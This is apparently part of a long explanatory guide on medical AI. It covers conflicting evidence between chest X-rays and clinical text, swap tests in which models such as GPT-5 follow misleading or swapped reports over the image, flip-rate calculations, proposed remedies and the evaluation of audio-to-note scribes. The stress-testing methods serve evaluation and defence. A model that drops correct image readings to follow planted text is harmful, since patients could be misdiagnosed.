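The second doctor's note changes nothing, because these doctors overlook shadowing equally often in patients with and without heart failure. In general, with $H$ for heart failure, $\bar H$ for its absence, $F$ for the film and $N$ for the note:

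$$\text{odds}(H\mid F,N)=\text{odds}(H)\times\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid \bar H)}\times\frac{P(N\mid H,F)}{P(N\mid \bar H,F)}$$

The last fraction is the note's likelihood ratio among patients whose films look like hers. It is 0.4 for the doctor who examined her and 1 for the doctor who didn't. Most real notes probably fall between the two, since doctors usually examine the patient and look at the film. The example also assumes the shadowing is real. If the model might have misread the film, even a doctor's glance at it is evidence about what it shows, and the estimate should come down somewhat.

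Double counting is easier to miss when the sources agree. If the second doctor had seen the shadowing and written "heart failure likely", that note would have a likelihood ratio of 2.8 across all patients. Multiplying the odds by it would raise the probability from 63% to 83%. If someone pasted the sentence into the next day's note, a reader who counted it again would reach 93%, all from one X-ray. To avoid this, a model needs to know who wrote each note, when, and what they had seen. Stripping out times and authors before feeding notes to a model removes much of that information.

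### How the history changes the radiologist's reading

Radiologists' reports aren't independent of the notes either, because radiologists usually read the reason for the request before they report. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, most of which had the same radiologists read the same images with and without clinical information. The information usually helped. In one study of 109 X-ray examinations, it raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84. Two studies found no change in accuracy, and the studies' median quality score was only 4 out of 9.

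But the history can also lead radiologists to report findings that aren't there. In a 1981 study with seven chest X-ray cases, radiologists detected 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated to them and 84% when it hinted at them. They also reported nine false positives, all suggested by the history. In a study of CT reports, the request contained wrong information in five cases, and seeing that information made the report less accurate in three.

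Timing matters too. When radiologists read children's X-rays, their accuracy score was 0.675 without a history and 0.745 when they received it first. When they received it only after looking, the score was 0.693, too close to 0.675 to rule out chance. This was one study with nine readers, but it suggests that the history works mainly by changing what radiologists notice. If a request asks about heart failure and the report then mentions probable heart failure, the report is partly an echo of the request. (Models can be led by text as well: Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, found that open models often abandoned a correct answer when they received another patient's text, and the next section covers such tests.)

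### When the labels come from reports

The cheapest way to label a large set of X-rays is to run software over their reports. CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, got most of its labels this way. If the model under test also receives the report, it can score well on these labels by copying from the report.

Suppose the reports are wrong about fluid around the lungs for 5% of films, and a test uses them as the answer key. A model that copies the report scores 100%. A model that reads every film perfectly scores 95%, because the test counts each report mistake it catches as an error. A model that reads 97% of films correctly, with errors unrelated to those in the reports, scores about 92%. The test ranks the three models in the wrong order because it marks answers incorrectly when the film and the report conflict.

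Something similar may explain a recent result. In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays and reports in CheXpert Plus, a later release of the same collection. Its AUROC was 0.966 with both sources and 0.964 with the report alone. A report normally states whether there is fluid, so the model could detect it almost without the X-ray. If the labels also came from the reports, the X-ray could hardly have helped. The small difference therefore doesn't show that X-rays add almost nothing to the diagnosis.

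*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) measured how much labels taken from images differ from labels taken from reports. Five radiologists labelled the images from 500 CheXpert studies without seeing the report or the history, and the majority vote set each label. Another radiologist labelled the same studies from the report's closing summary alone. The average agreement (kappa) between the two sets was 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how the researchers treated findings reported as uncertain. Agreement was highest for tubes and other devices, at 0.74.

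| Finding | Kappa | Main disagreement | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.51–0.61 | 65 cases in the report only | Reporting radiologist had earlier films, and thresholds differ |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.34–0.49 | 49 cases in the report only | Reporting radiologist knew it was clearing up |
| Enlarged heart | 0.29–0.34 | 101 cases on the image only | Radiologists often don't mention it in intensive care |
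| Widened centre of the chest | −0.05–0.10 | 223 cases on the image only | Labelling instructions |

The disagreement in the last row is mostly an artefact of the labelling instructions. The person labelling reports had to leave this broad category blank after marking an enlarged heart, so the average kappa overstates how much radiologists disagree. In the first two rows, the report may well be right, because someone who has seen last week's film can recognise a trace of remaining fluid that five experts with a single film would not mark.

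Jain and colleagues then trained a language model to predict, from a report's text, the labels that an image-reading model had given the X-ray. Its labels agreed with the five radiologists better than the labels humans had assigned from the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. They are useful for training on hundreds of thousands of X-rays, but less suitable for grading a model's answer about one patient, because the language model can infer an enlarged heart that the report never mentions.

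### Choosing a reference standard

A patient can have heart failure even when the film shows no fluid, so "Is there fluid on this film?" and "Does this patient have heart failure?" can have opposite answers. A tester should decide which question the model has to answer before choosing the standard to judge it by.

| Reference standard | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels taken from the report | What the radiologist wrote | Rewards copying, and misses whatever nobody mentioned |
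| Panel that sees only the image | What a reader can see on this film | Has no earlier films, and cannot detect illness that the film doesn't show |
| Panel that sees the whole record | What the patient probably had | May repeat errors in the notes it reads |
| A more sensitive test soon afterwards | Whether the finding was really there | Covers only patients who had the test |
| The patient's later course | Whether the disease became apparent | Treatment changes it, and doctors may record the disease late |

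The reference standard for a test of conflicting sources should come from evidence independent of those sources. If the image and the note disagree, a panel that has read the note is a poor judge of which is right.

*Lung Ultrasound Versus Chest Radiography for Acute Heart Failure* (Miger, Olesen and colleagues, 2025) used a design worth copying. It studied 240 consecutive patients aged 50 or over who came to hospital breathless but not critically ill. Each had an X-ray and a lung ultrasound on the same day. Low-dose CT served as an objective check on both, and cardiologists decided who had acute heart failure. With both the CT and the cardiologists' diagnosis, a tester can distinguish a model that missed visible fluid from one that correctly described a normal film of a patient with heart failure. This design costs far more than running software over old reports, so it will probably only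 ever be practical for a few hundred patients at a time.

### What the model should answer

When sources disagree, a model can choose one, report both, request more data or abstain. It should choose one when the other is plainly out of date. For example, it should use today's film over a sentence copied from last year, and flag the sentence it set aside so that somebody can correct the record.

Reporting both sources is better when both may be true. If the 67-year-old's X-ray were normal, a good answer would be that it shows no fluid, that her raised BNP and the three pillows still point to heart failure, and that a normal X-ray does not exclude it. The same applies if her chart lists a water tablet that she stopped taking a month ago. The prescription and her account are both accurate, and her doctor needs to know that they differ.

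Asking for more data makes sense when the answer could change what the doctor does. In an earlier section's example, the doctor orders an ultrasound scan of the heart if the risk is at least 20%. Both 41% and 63% are above that, so the doctor would order the scan wherever the note came from. If the decision were instead whether to start a treatment at a risk of 50%, it would depend on the note's origin. The most useful thing the model could do then is ask whether the doctor who wrote the note had examined the patient.

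Abstaining makes sense when the film may belong to someone else, because combining it with the patient's blood results would then be meaningless. Suppose 0.075% of films are misfiled, and a stark conflict with the record appears in half of those and in 2% of correctly filed films. After such a conflict, the chance of a mix-up is still only about 2%. But checking the name takes seconds, so the model should ask for that check before answering.

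A model can also abstain because the evidence is too evenly balanced. If the two kinds of wrong answer are equally bad, and passing a case to a doctor is a fifth as bad as an error, the model should pass on any case where its best answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the probability of heart failure is 41%, the best answer is "no heart failure", but it has a 41% chance of being wrong, so the model should pass the case to a doctor. A model that abstains on every case makes no errors but is useless, so testers should report the share of cases it answers alongside its accuracy on them. They also need an answer format that allows all four responses, not just yes or no.

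## Testing a model with contradictory and irrelevant inputs

A tester can find out which source a model follows by giving it sources that contradict each other. Suppose the model receives the 67-year-old's X-ray, which shows shadowing at both lung bases, with a report on another patient whose lungs were clear. If the model called the X-ray abnormal when it came with her own report but now calls it normal, it is showing text override, which means following the text when the image shows the opposite.

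### How to run a swap test

Restrepo and colleagues introduced the swap test in 2025 as Selective Modality Shifting. It requires a question with two possible answers and a set of images with matching text, half of them from patients with the condition.

1. Ask about each patient using their own image and text. This gives the baseline.
2. Keep the image and replace the text with that of a patient who has the opposite diagnosis.
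3. Restore the text and replace the image instead.
4. Remove the text and ask again, then restore it and remove the image.
5. Repeat both swaps with material from a different patient who has the same diagnosis.

The fifth step was added to the original method because some models change their answers whenever anything in the input changes. Lotfinia and colleagues included it when they swapped X-rays under yes-or-no questions that came with no report. Three of their multimodal models changed 48–54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, but only 22–26% when it had the same label. A fourth, Mistral Small 4, changed 15.0% and 13.6% respectively, so its changes were almost unrelated to what the X-ray showed. Without the same-label swap, it would have appeared to use the image a little.

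### GPT-5 and seven other models

The largest models tested this way so far include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital. Half the cases were normal, and the other half had exactly one of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The models had to answer yes or no to whether each X-ray was abnormal. The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

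| Model | Own image and text | Text swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

The study marked every answer against the original patient's diagnosis, which after an image swap is the diagnosis in the text. GPT-5's score of 0.82 in the last column therefore shows how often it followed the text, and should not be read as robustness. It gave the text's diagnosis 82% of the time and the diagnosis that fitted the new X-ray 18% of the time.

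That is the same result as in the text swap. Both swaps pair an image showing one diagnosis with a text describing the other, and only the scoring differs, so the two scores should add up to about 1. In every row they add up to between 0.98 and 1.00, so a developer who reports them as separate findings has measured the same thing twice.

With the X-ray removed, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 0.83 from the text alone, the same as with both inputs. A model that scored 0.83 using only the text would score 0.17 after a text swap, and these two scored almost exactly that. Yet they could interpret the X-rays to some extent, since they scored 0.67 and 0.68 from the image alone. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.50 from the image alone, no better than guessing.

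Adding the X-ray influenced MedGemma 4B's answers but made them less accurate, lowering its score from 0.81 with text alone to 0.76.

### Working out the negative flip rate

Accuracy before and after a swap doesn't reveal how many individual answers changed, because some wrong answers may become right. The negative flip rate (NFR) counts the harmful changes. Restrepo and colleagues define it in 2026 as

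$$\text{NFR}=\frac{\text{answers that were right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{answers that were right before the change}}$$

The paper reports an NFR of 0.619 for GPT-5 after the text swap and interprets NFR as the share of correct decisions that flipped. That figure is too low if the accuracies are correct. Of 1,000 answers, 830 were right before the swap and 180 were right after it. Even if all 180 were among the original 830, the other 650 must have flipped, which is 78% of the 830. The rate could be as high as 99% if all 820 answers that were wrong after the swap had been right before it.

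A different denominator explains part of the discrepancy. In the 2025 study, Restrepo and colleagues divided by all cases, including those the model initially got wrong. By that formula, Gemini 3 Pro's flip rate would be at least 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, which matches the printed 0.660. GPT-5's would be at least 0.65, so the printed 0.619 is still too low. The accuracies and the flip rate may come from different runs, though this is a guess based on the researchers' use of GPT-5's default settings, under which answers can vary from run to run.

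The paper understates the problem when it concludes that contradictory text reversed between a third and two-thirds of correct answers. By its own definition and the accuracies it reports, the share was at least 80% for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for Qwen2-VL and 63% for MedGemma 4B.

Anyone reporting an NFR should include the four counts behind it: answers right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times. Readers can then choose their own denominator. They should also report the NFR from a same-diagnosis swap, to show how many answers would have changed anyway.

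### Irrelevant reports and reworded questions

A hospital system that fetches old documents automatically will often give a model text unrelated to the question. To imitate this, Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 invent five earlier reports for each patient: a brain MRI, a CT scan of the abdomen, an ultrasound of the wrist, an X-ray of the knee, and an earlier chest X-ray. All were dated 3 to 12 months before the current X-ray. The invented reports were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and all abnormal if it was normal.

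With all five reports added, the strongest models lost little accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85. (The baselines differ from those in the swap test because the prompts were different.) MedGemma 4B fell from 0.84 to 0.80, MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71, and LLaVA 1.5 from 0.79 to 0.66. Oddly, the newer MedGemma did much worse than the older one, and the study doesn't explain why.

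This test is easier than the swap because the patient's current text was still there and correct. GPT-5 only had to work out which text was current, which the dates made easy, and could keep ignoring the X-ray. One of the five reports was also relevant. A clear chest X-ray from some months ago can show that a finding is new, as it did with the 67-year-old's shadowing. A better test would treat the knee and earlier chest reports separately, because a model should ignore the knee report but compare the earlier chest report with today's image.

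The researchers also phrased the same question as a plain question, as instructions to an assistant, as a formal consultation request and as a checklist. They measured agreement between answers to the four wordings with a version of kappa. Agreement in the swap-test setting was 0.75 for GPT-5, 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.42 for MedGemma 1.5 and 0.05 for Janus-Pro, a small general model. With the extra reports in the input, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose to about 0.95, but LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.39 to 0.23.

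A model that always copies the text will have perfect agreement, so high agreement doesn't show that a model is accurate. Low agreement is still a practical warning, because a hospital that tests MedGemma 1.5 with one prompt and then lets each department write its own has not tested the prompts the departments will use.

### A colleague's suggestion, a false history and a one-line claim

*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested subtler contradictions than swapped documents. Most of its cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz with a picture, a caption of varying length and five possible diagnoses. In the 2024 version of the preprint, GPT-4V Turbo answered 63% of 945 cases correctly with picture and caption, 48% with the caption alone and 37% with the picture alone. People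 who took the quiz averaged 49%.

Longer captions raised the model's accuracy but not people's. When the caption gave nothing away, people beat the model.

The researchers then added misleading text to the 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the picture alone. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's diagnosis in 68% of cases. An invented patient history pointing to the wrong disease reduced accuracy to 6.8%.

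The starting figure of 100% is partly due to luck. If the model either recognised a picture or guessed evenly among the five options, roughly two-fifths of those 348 answers were lucky guesses, and it would have got many of them wrong on a second try even without misleading text. But guessing would have spread the wrong answers across the other options, and most of them matched the option given in the text.

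Doctors are suggestible too. The previous section described radiologists who reported findings that only the history had suggested. How doctors would do with the same misleading text therefore matters a great deal, but the 2024 preprint tested people only on the original captions, so its 27% and 6.8% have no human score for comparison.

Park and Park (2026) tried an even shorter text in *When Prompts Mislead*, a small study of retinal photographs. They asked FundusExpert-1B, an eye model with a billion parameters, to tell bleeding from drusen (yellow deposits under the retina), using 50 photographs of each. Software made by their employer outlined the real lesion.

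| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 58% |
| Photograph with the lesion outlined | 75% |
| The same, plus one line naming the right finding | 85% |
| The same, plus one line naming the wrong finding | 46% |
| The same wrong line, plus an instruction to describe the lesions step by step first | 36% |

With only two possible answers, an accuracy of 46% means that the model gave the false line's answer 54% of the time. It had already been wrong in 25% of cases with no text, so the line misled it in roughly another 29%. This effect is smaller than in the chest X-ray study, and the paper's term "textual dominance" seems a little strong. The step-by-step result is more worrying. The model answered correctly for only 4 of the 50 photographs with bleeding, apparently because it wrote a description to fit the false claim. However, the study tested one very small model on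 100 images, and nobody checked the outlines against an expert's.

### When trusting the text is reasonable

A good objection to all these tests is that relying on the radiologist's report may be sensible, because it is a specialist's reading of the same image and usually a better one than the model could produce. In that case, the swap test penalizes the model for a sensible default only because someone switched the documents.

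GPT-5's scores support the objection. It was right 67% of the time from the image and 83% from the text. If those errors are independent, the two will disagree in about 39% of ordinary cases, and the text will be right in 71% of those. A model that can't tell which one is right in a given case should therefore always follow the text. GPT-5 would do better with the image alone only if more than about 24% of cases came with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, whereas the rate of misfiled X-rays cited in the previous section was 0.075%.

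How far the objection goes depends on what the text was.

| Study | Contradictory text | How much a doctor might trust such a text |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo and colleagues, 2025, chest X-rays | Another patient's radiology report | A great deal |
| Restrepo and colleagues, 2025, eye scans | Another patient's clinical notes and details | Quite a lot |
| Restrepo and colleagues, 2026 | Called a report in some places, and the indication or history in others | Depends which it was |
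| Buckley and colleagues | A colleague's suggestion, or an invented history | Somewhat |
| Park and Park | One unsigned line naming a finding | Very little |

The gap in the third row matters because the 2026 study reports the striking GPT-5 figures. A history such as "short of breath, known heart failure" gives a reason to expect fluid but doesn't describe the film, so a model that relied on it to settle the question would be making a clear mistake. If the text was the full report, the mistake is much less clear. Software extracted the labels in this collection from the reports, so GPT-5 should have scored well above 0.83 if it had the full reports. This suggests that the text was less complete, but it isn't conclusive.

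Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, come closest to answering the objection, because they varied the type of text while keeping the X-ray the same. A radiologist confirmed the main finding in each of 240 MIMIC-CXR cases, then rewrote three kinds of text (the reason for the request, the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one) so that they pointed to a different, plausible finding. Models chose from 12 possible findings. The researchers also tested misleading visual inputs, using another patient's earlier X-ray and an arrow pointing at the wrong place.

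Their main measure is the NFR defined above, calculated from the answers each model got right with the X-ray alone. They also measured it when the added context was accurate. The figures are averages over ten models.

| Added context | Flips when it is accurate | Flips when it is misleading | Difference, in points | Misled answers that match the false context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the request | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14 | 64.2% |
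| Report on an earlier X-ray | 28.1% | 60.9% | 33 | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note on this X-ray | 13.3% | 78.1% | 65 | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 7 | 18.0% |
| Arrow on this X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19 | 16.5% |

The second column is a reason for caution about every figure quoted so far, because even adding a true reason for the request flipped almost a third of the right answers. Many of those answers were shaky to begin with, since the models averaged only 24% from the X-ray alone, where guessing gives 8%. The accurate texts were also mostly real documents, which didn't always point exactly to the finding in question. If only the misleading version had been tested, the 45.6% flip rate would have been attributed entirely to the text's content, which probably accounts for about 14 percentage points of it.

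The differences are in the order the objection predicts. Models followed the preliminary note most, and that note deserves more trust than the others because it describes the current film. A model that reads films this badly is probably right to rely on it.

Relying on the earlier report is harder to excuse, because it was written before the current X-ray was taken. It does carry some information, since a patient who had fluid around the lungs last year is more likely to have it now. But the misleading version still flipped answers at a rate 33 percentage points higher than the accurate one. For the 67-year-old, the error that would matter is a model reading "lungs clear" in a report from fourteen months ago and repeating it about today's X-ray.

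The objection explains much of the text override, but not all of it. It also implies that better image reading would fix much of the problem. If GPT-5 had been right 90% of the time from the X-ray alone, following a text that was 83% accurate would clearly have been a mistake.

The objection is weaker against a different complaint, that the models gave no warning. As the previous section argued, the best response to a stark conflict is often to report both sources and ask someone to check. All of these tests scored a choice from a fixed list, with no option to point out a mismatch. Buckley and colleagues also looked at GPT-4V's explanations and found that it often reinterpreted the picture to fit the suggested disease. Confidence scores may not reveal a conflict either. When Restrepo and colleagues swapped the text in 2025, some models became confidently wrong, so a rule that sends only low-confidence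 cases to a doctor would have missed those errors.

### Newer models

Lee and colleagues ran their tests in May 2026, and three of the ten models they tested were newer than those in the GPT-5 study. None of the three did well on the X-rays. From the image alone, GPT-5.5 chose the right finding in 30.4% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 21.2%.

With a misleading preliminary note, these scores fell to 10.8%, 10.4% and 11.7%. An accurate note raised GPT-5.5's score to 70.8%. A misleading reason for the request did much less harm. GPT-5.5's score fell only to 27.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed, at 20.4%.

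The researchers set the commercial models to minimal reasoning effort and required single-letter answers, so the models might do better in ordinary use. The task, the text and the number of options also differ from those in the GPT-5 study, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, they give no reason to think the problem had gone away by GPT-5.5. Companies have since released newer models, and a hospital should run the test on the exact version it plans to buy.

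### Telling the model to trust the image

Adding an instruction to the prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but it has mostly failed. Restrepo and colleagues told their models to prioritize the image over the report, which made no meaningful difference. *Text Over Image* (2026) examined a different task, detecting AI-generated medical images, and found that telling models to ignore a misleading statement about an image's origin was largely ineffective.

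Lee and colleagues tested different prompts on the 73 cases that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly from the X-ray alone. With the usual prompt, misleading notes flipped the model's answer in 56 of them. Calling the X-ray the primary evidence made almost no difference (55 flips), but telling the model to prefer the image when the context disagrees with it reduced the number to 30. That instruction also reduced the flips caused by misleading earlier reports from 40 to 27.

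That is a useful improvement from one sentence, though 30 of 73 is still 41%. The researchers did not rerun the accurate notes with the new prompt. A model that gave all notes less weight would also flip less often, but it would lose most of the 40 points that an accurate note adds to GPT-5.5's score. Any test of a remedy therefore needs both accurate and inaccurate notes to show whether the model is judging them better or just discounting them all.

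### Training the image pathway separately

Since joint training tends to favour the text, as an earlier section explained, Gu and colleagues changed what UniMod's training rewards. Their model has to make three predictions for each patient, one from the image, one from the text and one from both, and it is penalised for errors in each:

$$L = L_{\text{both}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{text}}$$

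Even an informative note can't reduce $L_{\text{image}}$, so the image encoder has to keep improving. Another term pulls together the vectors for a patient's image and text, and a further one does the same for patients with the same diagnosis.

The results below are AUROCs for glaucoma, an eye disease, on 2,000 test patients with retinal photographs and clinical notes.

| Training | Both inputs | Notes only | Photograph only |
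|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each source | | 0.814 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary joint training | 0.716 | 0.703 | 0.627 |
| UniMod | 0.850 | 0.813 | 0.736 |

An ordinary jointly trained model did worse with both inputs than a separate model did with either one. With UniMod, the half of the model that handles each input does as well as a separate model, but no better, and using both inputs outperforms using the notes alone by 0.036. Gu and colleagues did not compare UniMod with a simple average of the two separate models, the late fusion that an earlier section recommended as a starting point. That average might have achieved much of the same gain.

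The more basic limitation is that they tested missing inputs but not contradictory ones. A model can interpret images well and still follow the text whenever the two conflict, as GPT-5 did despite its image-only accuracy of 0.67.

They also tried to remove the answer from the text. In their chest X-ray data, 97% of the report summaries mentioned "effusion", the term for the fluid the model had to detect, so they deleted every sentence containing "effusion" or "pleural fluid". A model given only the remaining text still had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.909 for one given only the X-ray. The remaining sentences evidently carried the same information, since fluid around the lungs tends to occur with other findings. Removing keywords therefore does little to stop a model from getting the answer from the report.

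Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026), in *CheXFuse*, found the same with a more thorough method. They blanked out negations, stock phrases and about half of the revealing clinical words in the findings sections of chest X-ray reports. A text-only model's accuracy at distinguishing normal from abnormal fell only from 95.3% to 94.9%, because the remaining sentence structure could still show which reports were normal. In one example, a normal report became a series of short sentences stating that the lungs are [blank], the heart is [blank] and the skeleton is [blank], a pattern not used to describe an abnormal chest.

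CheXFuse weights the image and text vectors before combining them, and it subtracts one attention pattern from another to filter out noise. With unaltered reports it reached 95.7%, or about one more correct answer in 211 test cases than the text-only model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The researchers did examine conflicts that arose naturally. In 38 of the 211 cases, the image-only and text-only models disagreed in all three training runs. The text was right in 37 of these cases and the image in one. CheXFuse gave the same answer as the text-only model in all 38, so it was right in 37. A model that ignored every X-ray would have got the same score, so this result does not show that CheXFuse can judge which source to believe.

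The evidence on whether CheXFuse can resist a wrong report is a single case, which it failed. One failure in one attempt is statistically compatible with any success rate up to 97.5%.

### Correcting the model from the inside

Other groups correct the model as it runs, without changing its training. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied ordinary pictures with conflicting captions, such as a red car described as another colour. In the models it examined, the early layers of the network favoured the answer shown in the picture, but the late layers switched to the one in the text. Its method detects a confident early answer that later disappears and restores it.

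*CRAFT* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical images. It alters the attention heads that seem to decide conflicts between inputs. Attention heads are the components that control which parts of the input influence each other. On two public sets of questions about medical images, this consistently made models follow misleading text less often and rarely turned right answers into wrong ones. The benefit was largest when the misleading text came immediately before the answer, so testers should try contradictory text in more than one position.

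The method in *Text Over Image* includes a stage in which the model judges the image without any text. In cases where misleading text had led the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma to change a correct answer to a wrong one, the method recovered 99–100% of the correct answers, while withholding the text alone recovered 92–97%. The test included only these cases, so it did not measure how often the method would turn correct answers into wrong ones when the text was right.

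A hospital can't modify a commercial model, but it can copy the image-only stage by asking the model about the X-ray first without the notes, then with them, and sending the case to a doctor if the answer changes. With GPT-5's accuracies, this could send up to about 39% of patients to a doctor, which is too many to be useful. The check is practical only with a model that reads the images well.

Testers have to create conflicts between image and text to find out whether any of these remedies works, because ordinary test sets contain so few. A hundred X-rays with text rewritten to contradict the image would be enough to estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points. Testing the same X-rays with accurate text would show how much the remedy worsens the model's performance when there is no conflict.

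## Turning a recorded consultation into notes and evidence

A consultation note becomes part of the text that models tend to rely on more than images, so a mistake in it can matter long after the visit. If software records the 67-year-old's consultation and drafts the note, the draft has to state correctly that she sleeps on three pillows and how her doctor reasoned. A busy doctor then has to catch any errors when checking it.

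### Two routes from sound to note

Most ambient scribes transcribe the conversation and have a language model turn the transcript into a note, so a misheard drug name can carry over into the note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch heart clinic, reports that the software transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as "plantenzorg" (plant care), and turned nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor will notice errors that absurd, but if the software mistook one water tablet for another, the note would look normal.

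Transcription also removes coughing, hesitation, stress and breathing difficulty, as Chun, Garcia Perera and colleagues (2026), in *The Beyond Transcription Challenge*, point out.

A direct model, which writes the note from the audio without a transcript, could in principle use those cues. But it has to process roughly ten times as many tokens for a ten-minute conversation, and current audio models perform much worse on longer recordings. Researchers have commonly found that the two-step route produces better notes, because direct models often add unsupported statements or leave out relevant ones.

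Neither route can capture what nobody says aloud. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the transcripts of 45 rehabilitation sessions with the therapists' own notes. About 55% of the statements in the notes had no support in the transcript, often because they recorded something the therapist had watched or measured, such as how the patient walked.

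A camera can capture some of the details that a sound recording misses. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The scribe got 98% of the details right with video and 81% with sound alone. For the strength and form of each drug, accuracy was 97% with video and 28% with sound alone, presumably because those details were visible on the packet and nobody read them out.

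### The Beyond Transcription Challenge

Chun and colleagues organised a competition, with entries due on July 1, 2026, to test whether openly available models could write faithful notes directly from audio. Privacy rules keep most real consultations out of public datasets, so the organisers used 8,800 synthetic ones, totalling about 1,300 hours. One language model wrote each conversation, speech software voiced it, and another language model wrote the reference note from facts in the script. Nine teams trained or adapted their systems on 7,200 of these conversations, and the official ranking was based on 600 others.

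The rules barred components from passing each other a transcript or any other text version of the conversation, even a list of medical terms. Only the final model could write anything based on the audio. The lightweight track allowed a single model of up to 6 billion parameters, while the heavyweight track allowed several models with up to 36 billion in total.

The official score, Concept F1, compares the medical concepts in the generated note with those in the reference note. For conversation $i$, software extracts a set of concepts from each, $C_i^{\text{pred}}$ and $C_i^{\text{ref}}$, and calculates

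$$P_i=\frac{|C_i^{\text{pred}}\cap C_i^{\text{ref}}|}{|C_i^{\text{pred}}|},\qquad R_i=\frac{|C_i^{\text{pred}}\cap C_i^{\text{ref}}|}{|C_i^{\text{ref}}|},\qquad F_i=\frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i}$$

Precision, $P_i$, is the share of the generated note's concepts that also appear in the reference. Recall, $R_i$, is the share of the reference's concepts that the generated note includes. The final score is the average of $F_i$ over all conversations. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

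Suppose the reference note for the 67-year-old contains four concepts: breathlessness, heart failure, BNP and furosemide. A draft includes all but BNP and adds that she denies cough and chest pain. The software ignores the word "denies" and counts cough and chest pain as two extras. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and the score is 0.67. Deleting the sentence about cough and chest pain would raise the score to 0.86, even though a doctor assessing a breathless patient wants to know that she has no chest pain. A draft that said "no heart failure" would also get full credit for mentioning heart failure.

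Because of such flaws, Chun and colleagues also had a language model split each note into separate claims and check them against the transcript. The model also rated how completely each note documents the conversation (coverage) from 1 to 5. The table gives results for the synthetic test set and for 275 recordings of people acting as doctor and patient.

| System | Concept F1, synthetic | Unsupported claims, synthetic | Unsupported claims, acted | Coverage, synthetic | Coverage, acted |
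|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, no extra training | 0.326 | 5.1% | 14.5% | 4.04 | 3.70 |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, no extra training | 0.318 | 19.0% | 21.8% | 4.80 | 4.69 |
| TalTech, lightweight winner | 0.543 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 4.49 | 3.85 |
| TalTech, heavyweight winner | 0.563 | 0.08% | 0.30% | 4.50 | 4.14 |
| ASLP, heavyweight | 0.506 | 0.94% | 0.79% | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Reference notes | | 0.20% | 0.17% | 4.66 | 4.27 |

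Training made a large difference. On the synthetic test, all four baseline models had rates of unsupported claims between 5% and 19%, while the best entries were well below 1%. The strongest teams fine-tuned an existing audio model and then used reinforcement learning to reward a high Concept F1. But two lightweight trained entries still made unsupported claims about 19% of the time on synthetic audio and about 35% of the time on the acted recordings.

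The untrained 30-billion-parameter model left out less than the winners, according to its coverage rating, but invented far more. A hospital that compared systems only on invention would miss this trade-off. ASLP ranked lower than TalTech partly because its notes recorded many symptoms that patients said they didn't have, which explains about 35% of its gap in Concept F1.

The competition did not establish that the direct route is better. The organisers ran two transcript-based systems for reference, and these scored 0.288 and 0.281 on a separate development set, below most of the untrained direct models' test scores. But neither had been trained on the challenge data. A fair comparison would give a transcript-based system the same training as TalTech's system.

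It also barely tested real speech. Chun and colleagues describe the results as transfer to real data, but all 275 recordings were of acted consultations. Of these, 272 were role-played interviews about respiratory problems, recorded with good sound quality, and the other three were more realistic. The synthetic audio doesn't reproduce hesitation or audible symptoms properly. The judging model was given only the transcript, so it might have marked a correct note of the 67-year-old's laboured breathing as unsupported.

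Changes that improve a note's structure can also make it less accurate. In *JYVA at BeTraC* (Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues, 2026), limiting the length of a baseline model's output and blocking repeated phrases raised the share of notes with the right structure from 47% to 98.5%. But the share with an unsupported claim, an unsupported number or runaway repetition rose from 26.5% to 60.5%, almost entirely because of unsupported numbers such as invented blood pressures. Training and a redesigned audio component then reduced that share to 7.5%.

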